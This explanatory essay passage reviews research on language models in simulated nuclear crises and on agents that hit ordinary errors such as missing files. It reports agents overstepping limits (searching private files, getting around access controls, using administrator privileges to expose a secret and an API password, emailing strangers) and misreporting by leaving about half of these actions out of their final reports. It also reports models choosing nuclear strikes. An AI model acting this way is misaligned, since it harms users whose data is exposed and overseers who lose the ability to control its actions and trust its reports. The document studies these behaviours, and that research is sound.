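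Further training doesn't always make behavior worse. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text, along with several models that had received further training. The prediction-only version was the least predictable and took the most violent actions. It once justified a nuclear attack mainly on the grounds that its country had the weapons. This may have been a reasonable prediction of some text on the internet, where people write thrillers and jokes about nuclear war, but the model hadn't been trained to predict what a president would do.

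Newer models haven't shown the reluctance to use nuclear weapons that human players showed in Cold War games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. No people played the same games, and the scenarios differed from the older ones, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the models differ from human experts. Their developers had also trained them to be useful rather than to act as generals and officials would.

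### When an ordinary task goes wrong

An assistant is much more likely to encounter a missing file than a nuclear crisis. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents simple tasks on a computer or the web and then introduced an error, such as a missing file, a file the agent lacked permission to read, or a website that blocked it for sending too many requests. No one was trying to trick the agent. Most runs used GPT-5, and others used models from Google, xAI and Anthropic.

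In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with such errors, or 65%, the agent took at least one action that the researchers rated medium or high risk. Agents searched through private files, got around access controls and emailed strangers. The agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports. Using the same method on 406 successful runs without errors, the researchers found only one medium-risk action and no high-risk ones.

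One agent couldn't read a file it had been asked about, so it searched the computer, found a log showing that it could use administrator privileges, and used them to print all the system's settings. These included the secret in the file and the researchers' password for OpenAI's service. While the researchers were setting up the study, another agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it went through all the text files in his public code. One of them contained test questions about making a biological weapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

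Jha and colleagues used language models to find and rate the risky actions. Human experts checked the categories and agreed with nearly all of them, but a second model agreed only 82% of the time on whether a run contained any risky action. The exact rate also depends on what counts as medium risk and the choice of errors. Several kinds of risky behavior became more common in more capable OpenAI models, and giving GPT-5 more time to think didn't reduce them.

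These agents weren't pure imitators. Jha and colleagues think developers have optimized them for completing tasks without teaching them enough about when to stop. A faithful copy of an administrator might have reported the missing file and waited, as many people would. But some people would have guessed a colleague's password, and the study had no human participants, so it can't show how much of the 65% departs from human behavior. The researchers have published the software that simulates the errors, so a company could give its administrator the same tasks, without telling her which ones will fail, and compare her responses with those of the AI trained to copy her.
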